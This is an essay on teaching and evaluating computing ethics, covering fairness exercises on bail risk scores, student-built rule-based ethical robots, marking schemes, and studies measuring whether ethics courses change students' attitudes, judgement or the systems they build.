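The student should also ask whether to trust the base rates, since the records include only the offenders who were caught. Chouldechova quotes FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Suppose group B had another 100 reoffenders whom the police never caught and the score had not flagged. The score would then have missed 190 of 400 reoffenders, or 47.5%, and the false negative rates that appear equal in the assignment would not really be equal.

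### Programming an agent and finding where its rules fail

In another kind of exercise, students write the moral rules themselves. *An AI Ethics Course Highlighting Explicit Ethical Agents* (Green, 2021) describes a pilot course for computer science undergraduates in which each project was to build a simple explicit ethical agent, one that uses moral premises to make decisions. The examples included a daycare robot, a robot bartender, a bank guard and a delivery drone. Students wrote the rules in Prolog, a language for logical reasoning, or as plain IF-THEN statements, so that a reader could follow the agent's reasoning.

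Students could use any ethical approach from the course. Some chose the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of duties, which includes keeping promises and not harming others. Others used the principles of medical ethics, or rule utilitarianism, which judges rules by their consequences. Students who had never used Prolog could use IF-THEN rules. Green evaluated the assignment informally and decided that future classes would need either more preparation in logic programming or a more expressive rule language.

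Green also plans to have students rebuild each agent with different ethical approaches and compare the results. This would improve the exercise, because a single working agent can make its theory look obviously right. For example, a bartender robot might serve a drunk customer another whisky if it were designed to put respect for autonomy first, but would refuse if it were designed to put avoiding harm first.

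*Scenario*, a rescue-robot exercise from Evan Peck of Bucknell University, exposes problems more simply. Students first code three provided sets of rules, which have correct answers. They then write their own rule for whom to save, first in words and then in Python, and look for discrepancies. A student who writes "save children first" will find that the code must specify whether a 17-year-old is a child.

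Other people are often better at finding the failures. In a 2021 competition, four graduate students from the University of Toronto designed rules for a robot that fetches things in the home of a single mother, her teenage daughter and a baby. According to the Open Roboethics Institute, which polled the public on the design, the robot was meant to prevent harm, respect privacy and act as an extension of the mother. It would not deliver alcohol while she was out, and it would give her gun only to her. Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021) reports that one judge asked what would happen if the mother was drunk and made a bad decision, and another asked whether the daughter should get the gun if an armed thief broke in. About 60% of the 172 people polled disliked the assumption that the mother's intentions and choices are always good.

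LearnRoboethics' *Teaching Modules*, which are based on the competition, tell students to look for problem cases by varying the object, who asks for it and who receives it. With six objects, three people who can ask and five possible recipients, including the dog, a program could list all 90 combinations instantly. But the list would include neither the drunk mother nor the thief, because the robot's rules have no variable for either. Students should therefore run the systematic test, then swap rules with another group and describe a situation that the other group's program cannot represent.

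### Marking the calculation and the choice separately

A marker must be able to give two students full marks for opposite recommendations. This scheme for the bail exercise gives ten marks for the calculation and ten for the choice.

| Part of the answer | Marks | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and rates | 4 | Correct figures for both groups |
| Derivation | 4 | Each step justified, with the exceptions |
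| Alternatives | 2 | Correct figures for at least one other way of adjusting the score |
| Which error matters more | 3 | A reason that refers to the people who suffer each error |
| Cost of the choice | 3 | Says who is worse off under the recommendation, and by how much |
| Objection | 2 | Answers a good argument for a different design |
| Whether to use the score | 2 | A clear position, and what evidence would change it |

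For example, one student might keep the original score because judges need a flag to mean the same thing for every defendant, and admit that this wrongly flags harmless people in group A more often. Another might reject the score because nobody should lose their liberty over a prediction, and admit that unaided judges may make more mistakes. Both could get all ten marks for the choice. A student who picks a design because "it has the most equal numbers" would lose marks for not explaining why those numbers should be equal.

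Students should have to pass both halves, or a good mathematician could skip the ethics and still get 50%. If a student makes an arithmetic mistake, the marker should judge the argument by the student's own figures, so that the student doesn't lose marks twice for the same mistake.

For the robot exercise, the calculation half becomes a check that the code does what the written rule says. Students earn the other half by identifying a realistic failure, revising the rule and explaining what the revision makes worse. Robohub's *RO-MAN Roboethics Competition* lists questions for judging an entry, including whether the robot is "just and fair towards all stakeholders", which is too vague to mark. LearnRoboethics has students turn each aim into a narrower question, such as how well the robot recognises unsafe objects for a particular request.

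Large classes are the main practical problem, because software can check students' calculations but not their reasons. The Colorado teachers left their ethical material unmarked partly because of this, and they suspect students would have taken it more seriously if it had counted toward their grade. They suggest short written answers, marking by other students, pass/fail grades or brief interviews. Reading 700 short answers at three minutes each would take 35 hours, which a team of teaching assistants could manage. Interviews take longer but make it harder for students to submit a chatbot's reasons as their own.

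The wording of the question also affects what the marks measure. Petelka, Finn and colleagues (2022) found in *Principles Matter* that students were more likely to consider the effects of technology on marginalised groups when the assignment directly prompted them to. To find out whether students notice such effects unprompted, a lecturer can give them the data and ask what, if anything, worries them before mentioning the two groups' error rates.

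### When ethics becomes a score to optimise

Kopec and colleagues report that some students expect a "concrete calculus" to settle ethical trade-offs, an attitude close to techno-solutionism. Ethics teaching is supposed to challenge this expectation, but a technical assignment whose final answer is a number may reinforce it.

*Lab 6* (MacCormick, 2025), from Dickinson College, has this problem. Students program a selfish car, which always protects its passengers, and a utilitarian car, which always minimises deaths. They run each through 10,000 random crashes and compare the average number of deaths. The utilitarian car does best because the lab scores cars on what that car is programmed to minimise. An optional extra is a car that never swerves if swerving would kill someone. It would do worse on this measure, but people who defend its rule do not think the number of deaths alone determines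 what the car should do. The lab teaches programming well, and would teach more ethics if students had to argue about whether average deaths was the right measure.

Fairness exercises can have the same fault. *dsld* (2024), which presents a software package for teaching statistics, defines the goal of fair machine learning as minimising the influence of sensitive variables, such as race, on predictions. The package lets students explore the trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but they start with fairness already defined for them. In the bail example, a score that never used group membership could still produce the same unequal false positive rates.

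Some experts also treat the COMPAS question as settled. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) describes it as widely accepted that equal error rates were the wrong test for COMPAS, but Chouldechova is open to equalising them and calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". If a lecturer marks either view as the correct answer, the assignment becomes a calculation again instead of an ethical choice.

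The order of teaching may help. Harvard's module introduces theories of wrongful discrimination before the formal criteria, so students have some basis for criticising those criteria. In Peck's rescue exercise, students move from simple rules to a points system for valuing people, then discuss how the change makes them feel about their program and whether they would trust it in a military operation.

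The bail exercise can do something similar with one extra question. Chouldechova notes that some risk scores exist to direct help to people, so a high-risk rating can benefit the person who receives it. Students could complete the assignment once for a county that jails the people it flags, and again for a county that offers them a place on a treatment programme. The percentages stay the same, but in the second county a false alarm wastes a place instead of jailing someone, and a miss leaves a person without help. Students who make the same recommendation for both counties have to explain why.

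## Measuring whether students change

A marker can tell whether a student argued well about the bail score, but some students could have written the same answer on the first day of term. To find out whether the course changed anything, a researcher has to question students before and after it, and preferably also question similar students who did not take it.

### What each instrument can detect

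The simplest instrument is a satisfaction survey. Harvard ran one after each of its pilot modules, and *Embedded EthiCS* reports that over 80% of the students in every course agreed that the sessions were interesting. That should reassure a lecturer who shares Vu's fear that science-minded students will resent ethics. But students can enjoy a session and learn nothing from it, so the survey doesn't measure any of Rest's four components of moral conduct.

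Attitude scales ask students how far they agree with statements about technology or ethics. Self-efficacy scales ask how confident they are that they can do something, such as raise an ethical concern. Confidence probably makes people more willing to speak up, which matters for Rest's fourth component, the character to act. But a self-efficacy score is the student's own estimate, and a student who has never had to contradict a manager has little to base it on.

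| Instrument | What students do | What it reaches in Rest's scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction survey | Say whether they liked the teaching | Nothing |
| Attitude scale | Agree or disagree with claims about design | Beliefs that may support sensitivity or motivation |
| Self-efficacy scale | Rate their own confidence | Their opinion of their sensitivity and ability to act |
| Defining Issues Test | Rank the considerations that matter in a moral dilemma | Judgement |
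| Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index | Agree or disagree with statements about computing, training and workplaces | Beliefs related to sensitivity and motivation; confidence related to acting |

Only the Defining Issues Test gives students a task. The other measures rely on students' descriptions of themselves, and people tend to give answers that make them look good, especially about ethics. A course can make this worse by teaching students which answers look good.

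### Toronto's comparison group

The University of Toronto has some of the best evidence on embedded modules because its researchers surveyed students who did not take them. In winter 2021, Diane Horton and colleagues added two modules on pandemic contact tracing to a second programming course for computer science majors. Students had to argue for an assigned stakeholder, such as a health official or somebody who put privacy first. A short writing task counted for 1% of the grade. The control group were students in a different second programming course without ethics modules.

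Both groups answered the same six questions about their interest in ethical issues and their confidence in dealing with them. The highest possible total was 42. *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, a reader's summary of the 2022 paper, gives the averages.

| | Taught (217 students) | Control (624 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 28.14 | 27.87 |
| After | 32.39 | 28.21 |
| Change | +4.25 | +0.34 |

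At the end, the taught students scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the control group. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average taught student scored higher than roughly 73% of the control group. On each question, the taught students gained about two-thirds of a point more than the controls, on what appears to be a seven-point scale.

This is a substantial change for two modules. The near-equal starting scores also make it unlikely that the taught students were already keener on ethics. But Horton and colleagues did not assign students at random, and the groups differed in other ways. Women made up 24% of the taught group and 38% of the control group, and the control group had a larger share of students whose parents had not gone to university. The groups also took different courses, so one of the courses might have changed students' confidence for reasons unrelated to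 the modules.

A control group doesn't solve the problem of students giving the expected answer. The taught students had just spent two classes with instructors who plainly wanted them to care about ethics, and the controls had not, so some of the four-point gain may be politeness. The total score also combines interest with confidence, so a student who became fascinated by privacy but no better at raising concerns about it could gain as much as one who learned to speak up.

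Horton and colleagues then studied students who had taken modules in several courses. They concluded in 2023 that more modules are not necessarily better, and that a modest number spread over a degree may be enough to sustain positive attitudes and confidence. This fits poorly with the Harvard founders' hypothesis of a cumulative effect. The scale had room for further gains, since the taught students in the first study averaged 32 out of 42.

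The two positions are compatible if some outcomes improve faster than others. A student's confidence might stop growing after two modules while their ability to identify overlooked stakeholders keeps improving. The Toronto scale would not detect that improvement. For a department with a limited budget, though, the 2023 result is a reason to put a few modules in well-chosen courses before adding one to every course.

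Researchers at Toronto are still collecting data. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Embedded Ethics Education Initiative*, they are following students over several years and into internships, and the programme now has over 10,000 enrolments a year.

### Northeastern's before-and-after study

Kopec and colleagues at Northeastern asked more specifically whether their values analysis modules changed the beliefs the modules were meant to change. They preregistered the study, meaning they published their hypotheses, rules for excluding responses and planned analyses in advance. This stopped them from searching the results for whatever happened to improve.

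Students rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) before and after the module. The statements are shortened here.

| Statement | Before | After | Change | Already gave the most desired answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All technology design is value-laden at several points | 3.87 | 4.21 | +0.34 | 24.9% |
| Designers should consider the moral implications of each choice | 4.57 | 4.65 | +0.08 | 64% |
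| Any design choice the law fully permits is morally permissible | 1.80 | 1.61 | −0.19 | 50.3% |
| Designers need to engage with experts from a range of disciplines | 4.54 | 4.61 | +0.07 | 61.4% |
| Before enrolling, I was confident I only wanted to major in computing | 3.63 | 3.71 | +0.08 | – |

The last statement was a check, since the module could not alter how confident students had been before university. The answers to it should have stayed the same, but they rose by 0.08, as much as the answers about moral implications and slightly more than those about other disciplines. Kopec and colleagues therefore compared each change with the change in the check statement, and only the first and third statements still showed a significant effect.

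The third result is more convincing than its size suggests, because students' agreement that legal choices are morally permissible fell. If they had drifted towards agreeing with everything, it would have risen too. The first result is the largest, equivalent to about one student in three moving up one step, but it depends on how students understood the word "value-laden". Some may have already believed that designers build their own priorities into products, and learned the philosophical term for it from the module.

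The study had no control group, so something else that term, such as a news story or another class, could have changed the beliefs it measured. Only 189 of the 416 enrolled students supplied a usable pair of surveys, partly because many filled in the wrong survey or filled one in more than once. Students who follow survey instructions carefully may well be the ones who pay attention in ethics modules.

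The starting scores matter as much as the changes. Kopec and colleagues designed the modules to correct beliefs they thought were common, but before the module began, half of these students already strongly rejected the claim about the law, and nearly two-thirds strongly agreed that designers should consider the moral implications of each choice. Either the students who hold the beliefs didn't finish the surveys, or the beliefs are less common than their teachers thought, or students endorse a principle on a survey and forget it when they design something. The third possibility would be the most worrying, and a better attitude scale would not detect it.

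After the module, students also rated its effects on themselves. They tended to agree that it had improved their ability to notice ethical implications (4.13), motivated them to address ethical concerns in their careers (4.03) and made them better able to find help with such concerns (3.88). To check for flattery, the researchers asked whether the module had improved their programming, which it had not tried to do. The average was 2.58, below the midpoint, and Kopec and colleagues concluded that flattery was not a real concern. The result does show that students weren't agreeing with everything, but a student who wants to please an ethics teacher will praise the ethics teaching and has no reason to claim that a discussion of self-driving cars improved their programming.

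### The index and techno-solutionism

Toronto and Northeastern each wrote their own questions, so nobody can compare their results directly. Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, tried to fix this with a common questionnaire. They tested it on two samples of American computing students and professionals recruited through Prolific, which pays people to answer surveys. The second sample had 464 people, and 62% of those with usable data said they had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism.

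The index contains several separate scales. Padiyath and colleagues compared people who had and had not taken a course, adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and whether they were still students, and reported the result as a standardised coefficient, β. Because the course question has only two answers, a β of .30 here corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations between the groups.

| Scale | What a high scorer believes | β | Gap in standard deviations |
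|---|---|---|---|
| Personal effectiveness | I understand the ethical issues and could raise them with colleagues | .30 | 0.62 |
| System responsiveness | Workplaces listen to ethical concerns and deal with them | .27 | 0.56 |
| Techno-solutionism | Computing can solve any problem, and the right technique can correct any bias | .17 | 0.35 |
| Valuing ethics training | Software engineers should learn about social and ethical effects | .11 | 0.23 |
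| Valuing marginalised perspectives | Public software needs input from marginalised groups | .08 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| Valuing technical training | Software engineers should learn databases, algorithms and so on | −.01 | None |

The first two rows together make up what Padiyath and colleagues call agency. They regard the result as encouraging, and it is, with some reservations. One of the personal effectiveness statements is that the respondent knows more about ethics than most of their peers. Someone who has taken an ethics course might truthfully agree without having become more capable. System responsiveness is even harder to interpret. The engineers David Widder studied often lacked the power to fix the problems they found. They would presumably score low on it, and their low scores would be accurate, so a course that prepared students well for an unhelpful employer might reduce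 their scores.

The third row is surprising because ethics teachers generally try to discourage techno-solutionism. Padiyath and colleagues suggest that courses may inadvertently present ethics as a set of technical puzzles, which is plausible because many assignments ask students to repair a biased dataset. Vu's guarantee of "machine neutrality" is close to the scale's statement that the right techniques can always correct bias in a dataset, so a student whose ethics course was built on that guarantee would probably score high.

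### Were the reversed items scored correctly?

The published index reverse-codes the techno-solutionist statements, so strong agreement earns a low score. If Padiyath and colleagues had used those reversed scores in their comparison, the positive β would mean that people who took ethics courses were *less* techno-solutionist, not more.

The researchers do not state which scores they compared, and the evidence is mixed. In the first sample, a statement favouring human judgement and an opposing one favouring computation clustered together with the same sign, which suggests the researchers had already reversed one of them. For the second sample, which supplied the results about ethics courses, they list the techno-solutionist statements without the reversal mark.

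The other results from the second sample support the published reading. Women and non-binary respondents placed more value on marginalised perspectives than men did, and scored lower on techno-solutionism. If the techno-solutionism scores were reversed, these respondents would be both keener than men to consult marginalised groups and more convinced that computing benefits everyone equally, which is an odd combination. People with high techno-solutionism scores also tended to think that workplaces respond well to ethical concerns (a correlation of .44). This makes sense if both scales measure optimism, but much less if the high scorers are critics of technology. Padiyath and colleagues are therefore probably right about the direction, but anyone who plans to build on the result should ask them how they coded the responses.

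### Why the survey cannot show what courses do

Even with the direction settled, the index results do not show that ethics courses caused anything. The survey is cross-sectional, meaning it questioned each person once. It compares people who took a course with people who did not, and the two groups may have differed before any course began.

Suppose a confident, optimistic student who likes discussion signs up for an ethics elective, while a classmate who dreads public speaking avoids it. Ten years later, both answer the survey. The first student feels more able to raise concerns, thinks employers will listen and expects technology to solve most problems. The survey would show the pattern that Padiyath and colleagues found even if the elective had taught the first student nothing. Adjusting for age and gender doesn't remove this difference in temperament.

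People who tend to agree with any statement would score high on both agency and techno-solutionism, which could produce similar results. The last row of the table counts against this explanation, because people who had taken an ethics course were no more enthusiastic about technical training than people who had not, even though those questions also invited agreement.

The question about courses was also crude. A term of moral philosophy and a short course on professional conduct both counted as "yes", and Padiyath and colleagues note that the question may miss ethics taught within technical courses. These figures are therefore not a sound basis for choosing between the two forms of teaching.

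It is better to give the index to the same students before and after a course, as its designers recommend. The researchers also wrote questions about whether students understand the limits of computing, but people's answers were so inconsistent that the questions did not work as a scale. A department can therefore measure whether its course increases students' techno-solutionism, but it has no reliable scale yet for the understanding of computing's limits that should replace it.

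### Moral judgement is harder to move

The Defining Issues Test is the standard measure of moral judgement, and most of its results are less encouraging. James Rest and colleagues based it on the work of the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, who thought people's moral reasoning develops in stages. At first they appeal to their own interests, then to rules and social expectations, and some eventually appeal to principles by which they can judge the rules themselves. Kohlberg called reasoning from such principles *post-conventional*.

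The test presents short dilemmas, such as whether a poor man should steal food from a rich hoarder during a famine. Each comes with a list of considerations, and the test-taker picks the four most important and ranks them. A post-conventional consideration earns four points if ranked first, three if second, two if third and one if fourth. The total, as a percentage, is the *P score*. A newer measure, the *N2 score*, also rises when people give low importance to self-interest.

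Drake, Griffin and colleagues (2005), in *Engineering Ethical Curricula*, gave the second version of the test to three groups at Georgia Tech. In the first, 129 students took a full-semester ethics course from a lecturer with a doctorate in philosophy. In the second, 109 students had a module in an industrial engineering course, with two lectures, two short cases in class and a group assignment. In the third, 26 students in a probability course had no ethics teaching. Neither the full course nor the module produced a significantly larger improvement than the probability course.

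The result is striking because the full course had all the staffing and time its supporters could want. But with only 26 controls, the researchers had a good chance of detecting an advantage only if it was large, roughly 0.6 standard deviations in how much students' scores changed. They could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Drake and colleagues' later summary reports that scores rose by less than 0.2 standard deviations in the full course and fell slightly in the module group. A gain that small would be disappointing even if the teaching caused all of it.

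*Measures of Ethics and Social Responsibility Among Undergraduate Engineering Students* (Howland, Jesiek and colleagues, 2024) reviews other studies, which have had mixed results. Michael Loui found modest gains after engineering students studied a video case. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between first-year and final-year students at one American university. Justin Hess and colleagues taught an approach to ethical reasoning in a graduate engineering class, and their students improved on a test of engineering dilemmas but not on the Defining Issues Test.

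The Hess result has two possible explanations. The general test may be too remote from engineering to detect what engineers learn, in which case Drake and colleagues used the wrong test, a possibility they raise themselves. Or the engineering test may be so close to the course material that students did well by recognising it. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by testing the students on engineering dilemmas from a field the course never mentioned.

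A larger American study shows that a change in one component can reveal little about another. Researchers surveyed engineering undergraduates at 18 institutions and tested 450 of them again two years later. Their scores on the Defining Issues Test had risen, but their knowledge of engineering ethics had not meaningfully improved, and they had become more likely to cheat.

Some critics would question whether a higher score is better. *Ethical Development in Undergraduate Engineering* (LaPatin, Poleacovschi and colleagues, 2021) reports preliminary results from a survey of engineering students in which liberals scored higher than conservatives, and less religious students higher than very religious ones. Liberal students may reason better, but it is equally possible that a religious student who ranks a commandment first has thought hard about it and lost points for the conclusion. This makes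 the test a doubtful basis for grading individual students. Comparing the same group's scores before and after a course is safer, since most people's politics and religion change little in one term.

### Does concern for the public fall during a degree?

Vu assumes that engineers leave university without ethics because nobody taught it to them. The sociologist Erin Cech raised the possibility that engineering degrees weaken the concern for others that students arrive with. *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?* (Cech, 2014) followed students at four American colleges. The study began in 2003, according to *Technology and a 'culture of disengagement'* (eCampus News, 2014). Cech asked students how important it was to them to help others in need, promote racial understanding, be active in their community and improve society. On a four-point scale, the average fell from 2.94 in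 the first year to 2.74 in the fourth.

The students also thought their programmes emphasised ethical and social issues less than mathematics, science and technical knowledge. In an interview with the National Society of Professional Engineers in the US, Cech partly blamed what she calls depoliticisation, the belief that engineers can and should keep culture and politics apart from technical work. If she is right, an ethics module has to counter what students learn in the rest of the degree.

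Howland and colleagues repeated this part of her study with nearly identical questions at four other American universities between 2015 and 2019. Their 278 students started at 2.97, almost the same as Cech's, and finished at 2.95. They became more likely to reject the idea that an engineer's first duty is to the employer.

It is unclear why the results differ. The students attended different universities more than a decade apart. Howland and colleagues point out that their study spanned the 2016 presidential election and intense public argument about race, which may have kept students' attention on social questions. Their participants had also volunteered for a survey about ethics and stayed in it for four years. Cech found a real decline in her sample, but studying engineering evidently does not always cause one.

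Howland and colleagues credit engineering ethics education with helping to offset the technical emphasis of the degree. Their data cannot support that, because they did not compare students who had received such teaching with students who had not. Other experiences over the four years could also have influenced the students. In *Senior Engineering Students' Reflection on Their Learning of Ethics and Morality*, Howland, Kim and Jesiek (2022) interviewed 33 final-year students about what had shaped their ethical views. Of these, 26 mentioned internships or other work placements, 24 mentioned coursework and 22 mentioned their families.

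Cech's result also shows why evaluating a course requires a comparison group. Suppose concern for the public falls by 0.2 points among students who get no ethics teaching and stays level among those who do. The course has worked, but a before-and-after survey of its own students would show no change, and the department might cancel it.

### What the pooled results add

When single studies disagree, researchers often combine them in a *meta-analysis*, which averages their results on a common scale. Alison Antes and colleagues did this in 2009 for 26 evaluations of ethics teaching in the sciences. The teaching was modestly effective overall, according to the abstract reproduced in InterNICHE's *Studies Database*. A programme's effectiveness was related to its content and teaching methods, among other things. A later meta-analysis of 66 studies, with 10,069 participants, found sizeable benefits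 and considerable improvement over the previous decade.

The evidence from business schools is less encouraging. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction*, which combined results from 25 programmes, found that instruction had a minimal impact on ethical perceptions, behaviour and awareness.

The reviews of science teaching report the most encouraging results in this literature, but a computer science department should be careful about applying them to its own courses. Much of the teaching they cover is about research integrity, such as how to handle data honestly and when to credit a co-author. Those subjects have rules that a teacher can explain and test, but there is no comparable rule for deciding which kind of error is more acceptable in a bail score.

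Averaging results across courses can also hide whether the outcome that matters changed. Suppose one course teaches students to recite a code of conduct and has a large effect, while another tries to improve their judgement and has none. Pooling the two produces a moderate effect that neither course had. *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, a newer meta-analysis of 75 effects from 30 studies published between 1990 and early 2020, concludes that researchers should analyse different learning outcomes separately. In *How Do We Know What Works?*, Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues also begin their critique of evaluation methods with the large differences in effectiveness between programmes that earlier reviews had averaged.

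Separating the outcomes makes the computing and engineering results look less contradictory, because a short module may well change students' confidence and beliefs without improving their judgement.

### How a department could test its own module

A department can get better evidence than most of these studies provide without spending much, if it plans the comparison before term starts. The simplest way is to give everyone the module, but at different times. A lecturer could randomly assign half the students to take it in week 4 and the other half in week 9, and survey everyone in weeks 1 and 7. In week 7, the week 9 group is a control group with the same course and lecturer. Students will talk to each other, which may slightly shrink the difference between the groups.

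To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as big as Toronto's, a researcher needs about 45 students in each half of the class. Detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations, about the most that Drake's full course achieved, would take nearly 400 in each half. A lecturer who finds no significant effect in a class of 60 has therefore learned very little, and should combine results from several years before drawing a conclusion.

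Running the survey in class, with one link for everyone, is easy and would avoid many of the mix-ups that made Kopec and colleagues lose more than half of their data at Northeastern. They suspect that a seven-point scale would have registered more change than their five-point one, because so many students chose the most extreme answer at the start.

The lecturer should add at least one question that doesn't mention ethics. For example, students could read a one-page plan for a program that schedules supermarket shifts and list everything they would want to check before its release. Some will write about running time and database errors, while others will ask what happens to a parent who can't work evenings. A grader who doesn't know which students have taken the module, or whether an answer comes from week 1 or week 7, can then count how many raised a concern about the people affected. This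 measures moral sensitivity much more directly than asking students whether they are sensitive, and it gives students who want to please the lecturer fewer clues about what to write.

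## Testing whether engineers build different systems

A student who notices an overworked parent in a supermarket's shift plan has shown moral sensitivity, but the last step of Vu's argument is about the systems engineers build after being taught ethics. An attitude score doesn't measure those systems. A student can leave an ethics module more interested and more confident, and still delete every incomplete record from next term's project. Another may pick up the habit of checking error rates for each group from one lab session, without any change in attitude.

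Few researchers have made this comparison, and the best-known experiment tested brief interventions instead of a course.

### One assignment, four conditions

For *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues asked roughly 400 machine-learning engineers to each write a program that predicts people's maths scores from the biographical details on a job application. The engineers ran their programs on 20,000 people outside the training data, which produced 8.2 million predictions. All 20,000 had taken the OECD's international numeracy test, so the researchers could check every prediction against a real score.

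Most of the engineers were attending a machine-learning bootcamp at a university and did the task as graded homework. More than half of the students already had a degree, and 31% had worked as software engineers for a household-name company. The researchers also hired 60 freelancers with an average of nearly four years' experience.

A computer assigned each engineer at random to one of four groups.

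| Group | Training data | Help with bias |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Skewed | None |
| Better data | Representative | None |
| Reminder | Skewed | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased |
| Reminder and guide | Skewed | The reminder, plus a short, jargon-free paper on correcting for unrepresentative data |

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua's (2019) registered plan for the experiment, also titled *Biased Programmers?*, describes the skewed version as a "dataset of convenience" whose members fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths. A program trained on it would tend to underrate women. One standard correction is to give more weight to the kinds of people the data underrepresents. For example, if women with high scores make up 5% of the training data but 15% of the population, the program can count each of them three times.

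The researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy within each group. To test for discrimination directly, they fed the programs pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender.

### Data, reminders and advice

Better data did the most to reduce bias. A third of its benefit came from the engineers' own effort. Those with better data worked longer and responded more to the rewards, probably because an extra hour of work achieves more when the data is good. That one-third is the only effect size in the experiment's four-page published summary, which otherwise gives only the direction of each result and refers readers to a longer manuscript. Cowgill's (2026) CV still lists the experiment as a 2020 conference paper. The summary is therefore good evidence about which interventions helped, but not about how much.

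The reminder made predictions more accurate, mainly by reducing variance instead of bias. This matters to anyone who hopes that awareness will produce fairer systems, because predictions can become more consistent without becoming fairer. Suppose a woman's true score is 270, and three engineers' programs predict 220, 250 and 280. The average prediction is 250, which is 20 points too low, and the average miss is about 27 points. If a reminder makes the engineers more careful, their programs might predict 240, 250 and 260. The average miss falls to 20 points, but the average prediction is still 20 points too low.

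Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most did not follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had warned in their plan that programmers might misunderstand the new techniques, ignore them or apply them incorrectly.

The study doesn't show that the guide works for anyone who understands it, because the researchers randomised who received the guide, not who understood it. Better engineers were probably more likely to understand it. Suppose the guide had no effect, and 30 of every 100 engineers are skilled. The skilled engineers' programs underrate women by 10 points and the others' by 20, so the reminder group, which contains both kinds, averages 17. In the guide group, only the skilled engineers understand the advice. They average 10, so the guide seems to have helped them, and the rest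 average 20, so it seems to have harmed them. A fair test compares everyone who received the guide with everyone who received only the reminder.

The experiment also provides evidence on whether attitudes predict what people build. The engineers took an implicit association test, which uses reaction times to measure how strongly people link gender with careers. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of minorities or engineers with less implicit bias wrote less biased programs. However, two men's programs tended to make similar errors, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy. This is a reason to build mixed teams, but it doesn't suggest that any one member will remove the bias.

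None of this was a trial of ethics education. The guide was a paper handed out with the homework, which gave students no practice and nobody to ask, so a good course might do much better. The task was also easier than many real ones because the researchers scored predictions on a representative population. An engineer who corrected the skew could therefore expect a better grade. In the bail exercise, by contrast, making error rates equal involves a trade-off, and Cowgill's engineers never had to decide whether to accept one like it.

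### Does feeling responsible help?

Perhaps engineers ignore such advice because they think bias is somebody else's job. *'It wasn't me'* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) tested whether a short text could change that belief. In a five-minute online survey, 263 programmers in the United States each received one of two texts at random. One claimed that leading experts see programmers' role as mainly technical and fairness as the job of companies, governments and other teams. The other claimed that experts think programmers share responsibility for preventing bias.

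The programmers then rated nine statements about what they would do, on a scale from 1 to 7. They also answered questions about whether society should try to make groups more equal.

| Programmers | Average intention after the "technical role" text | Average intention after the "shared responsibility" text | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.72 | 5.36 | 0.39 |
| More tolerant of inequality | 3.71 | 5.02 | 0.79 |
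| Less tolerant of inequality | 5.61 | 5.70 | 0.05 |

Nearly all the difference came from the programmers who were more tolerant of inequality. That would be good news for teachers, since an appeal to responsibility seems to reach the people who start out least interested. But the researchers split the sample at its median, 2.5 out of 7, so the "more tolerant" half included many who leaned towards equality.

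The experiment had no group that read neither text, so the responsibility text may have raised intentions, or the other text may have lowered them by giving programmers an excuse backed by an expert. If the other text lowered them, the result is a reason for managers to stop telling engineers that ethics is not their job, but it doesn't show that a lecture on responsibility would help.

The responsibility text also came close to giving programmers the answers. It told them to ensure that their creations "do not cause further harm to marginalized groups", and minutes later they rated the statement "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups." Agreeing with such similar wording so soon afterward is weak evidence of a lasting intention.

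### From intention to code

A programmer who sincerely intends to correct bias still has to notice it in the data, choose a suitable remedy and apply it correctly. Suppose 80 out of 100 programmers have this intention, and half of those who reach each step complete it. That would leave 10 corrected programs. If a course persuaded all 100 but taught them nothing else, the number would rise to between 12 and 13. If the course instead left intentions unchanged but raised the success rate at each step from a half to three-quarters, the number would rise to about 34.

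The numbers are invented, but Cowgill's experiment suggests that people do drop out at the later steps. Most engineers in the guide group did not follow the advice, even though they knew that bias was possible, had a description of the remedy and could earn a better grade by using it. Some may not have cared, but a stronger sense of responsibility would not have helped those who could not apply the method.

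### The ACM code of ethics

Ethics courses often include professional codes, and the ACM intends its own to "serve as a basis for ethical decision making". *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half learned that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards, while the others learned that it was based on the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text.

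Everyone then chose between two actions, or "unsure", in 11 situations. Many came from questions programmers had posted online about matters such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers. The code of ethics made no statistically significant difference to any of the decisions, among students or professionals. Leaving out the students who had barely looked at it did not change the result.

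McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have revealed an effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, they could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 27 percentage points or more. In the situation about a responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 59% of the others. A 12-point difference would matter to a profession, but this study couldn't confirm it or rule it out. The control group had also just read that their employer cared about ethics, so the experiment compared a code with a general appeal to ethics rather than with no mention of ethics at all.

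One situation resembled the "Dieselgate" scandal, in which Volkswagen's cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write test-evading software, including 21 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal afterwards said they would write the software, compared with 12 of the other 44.

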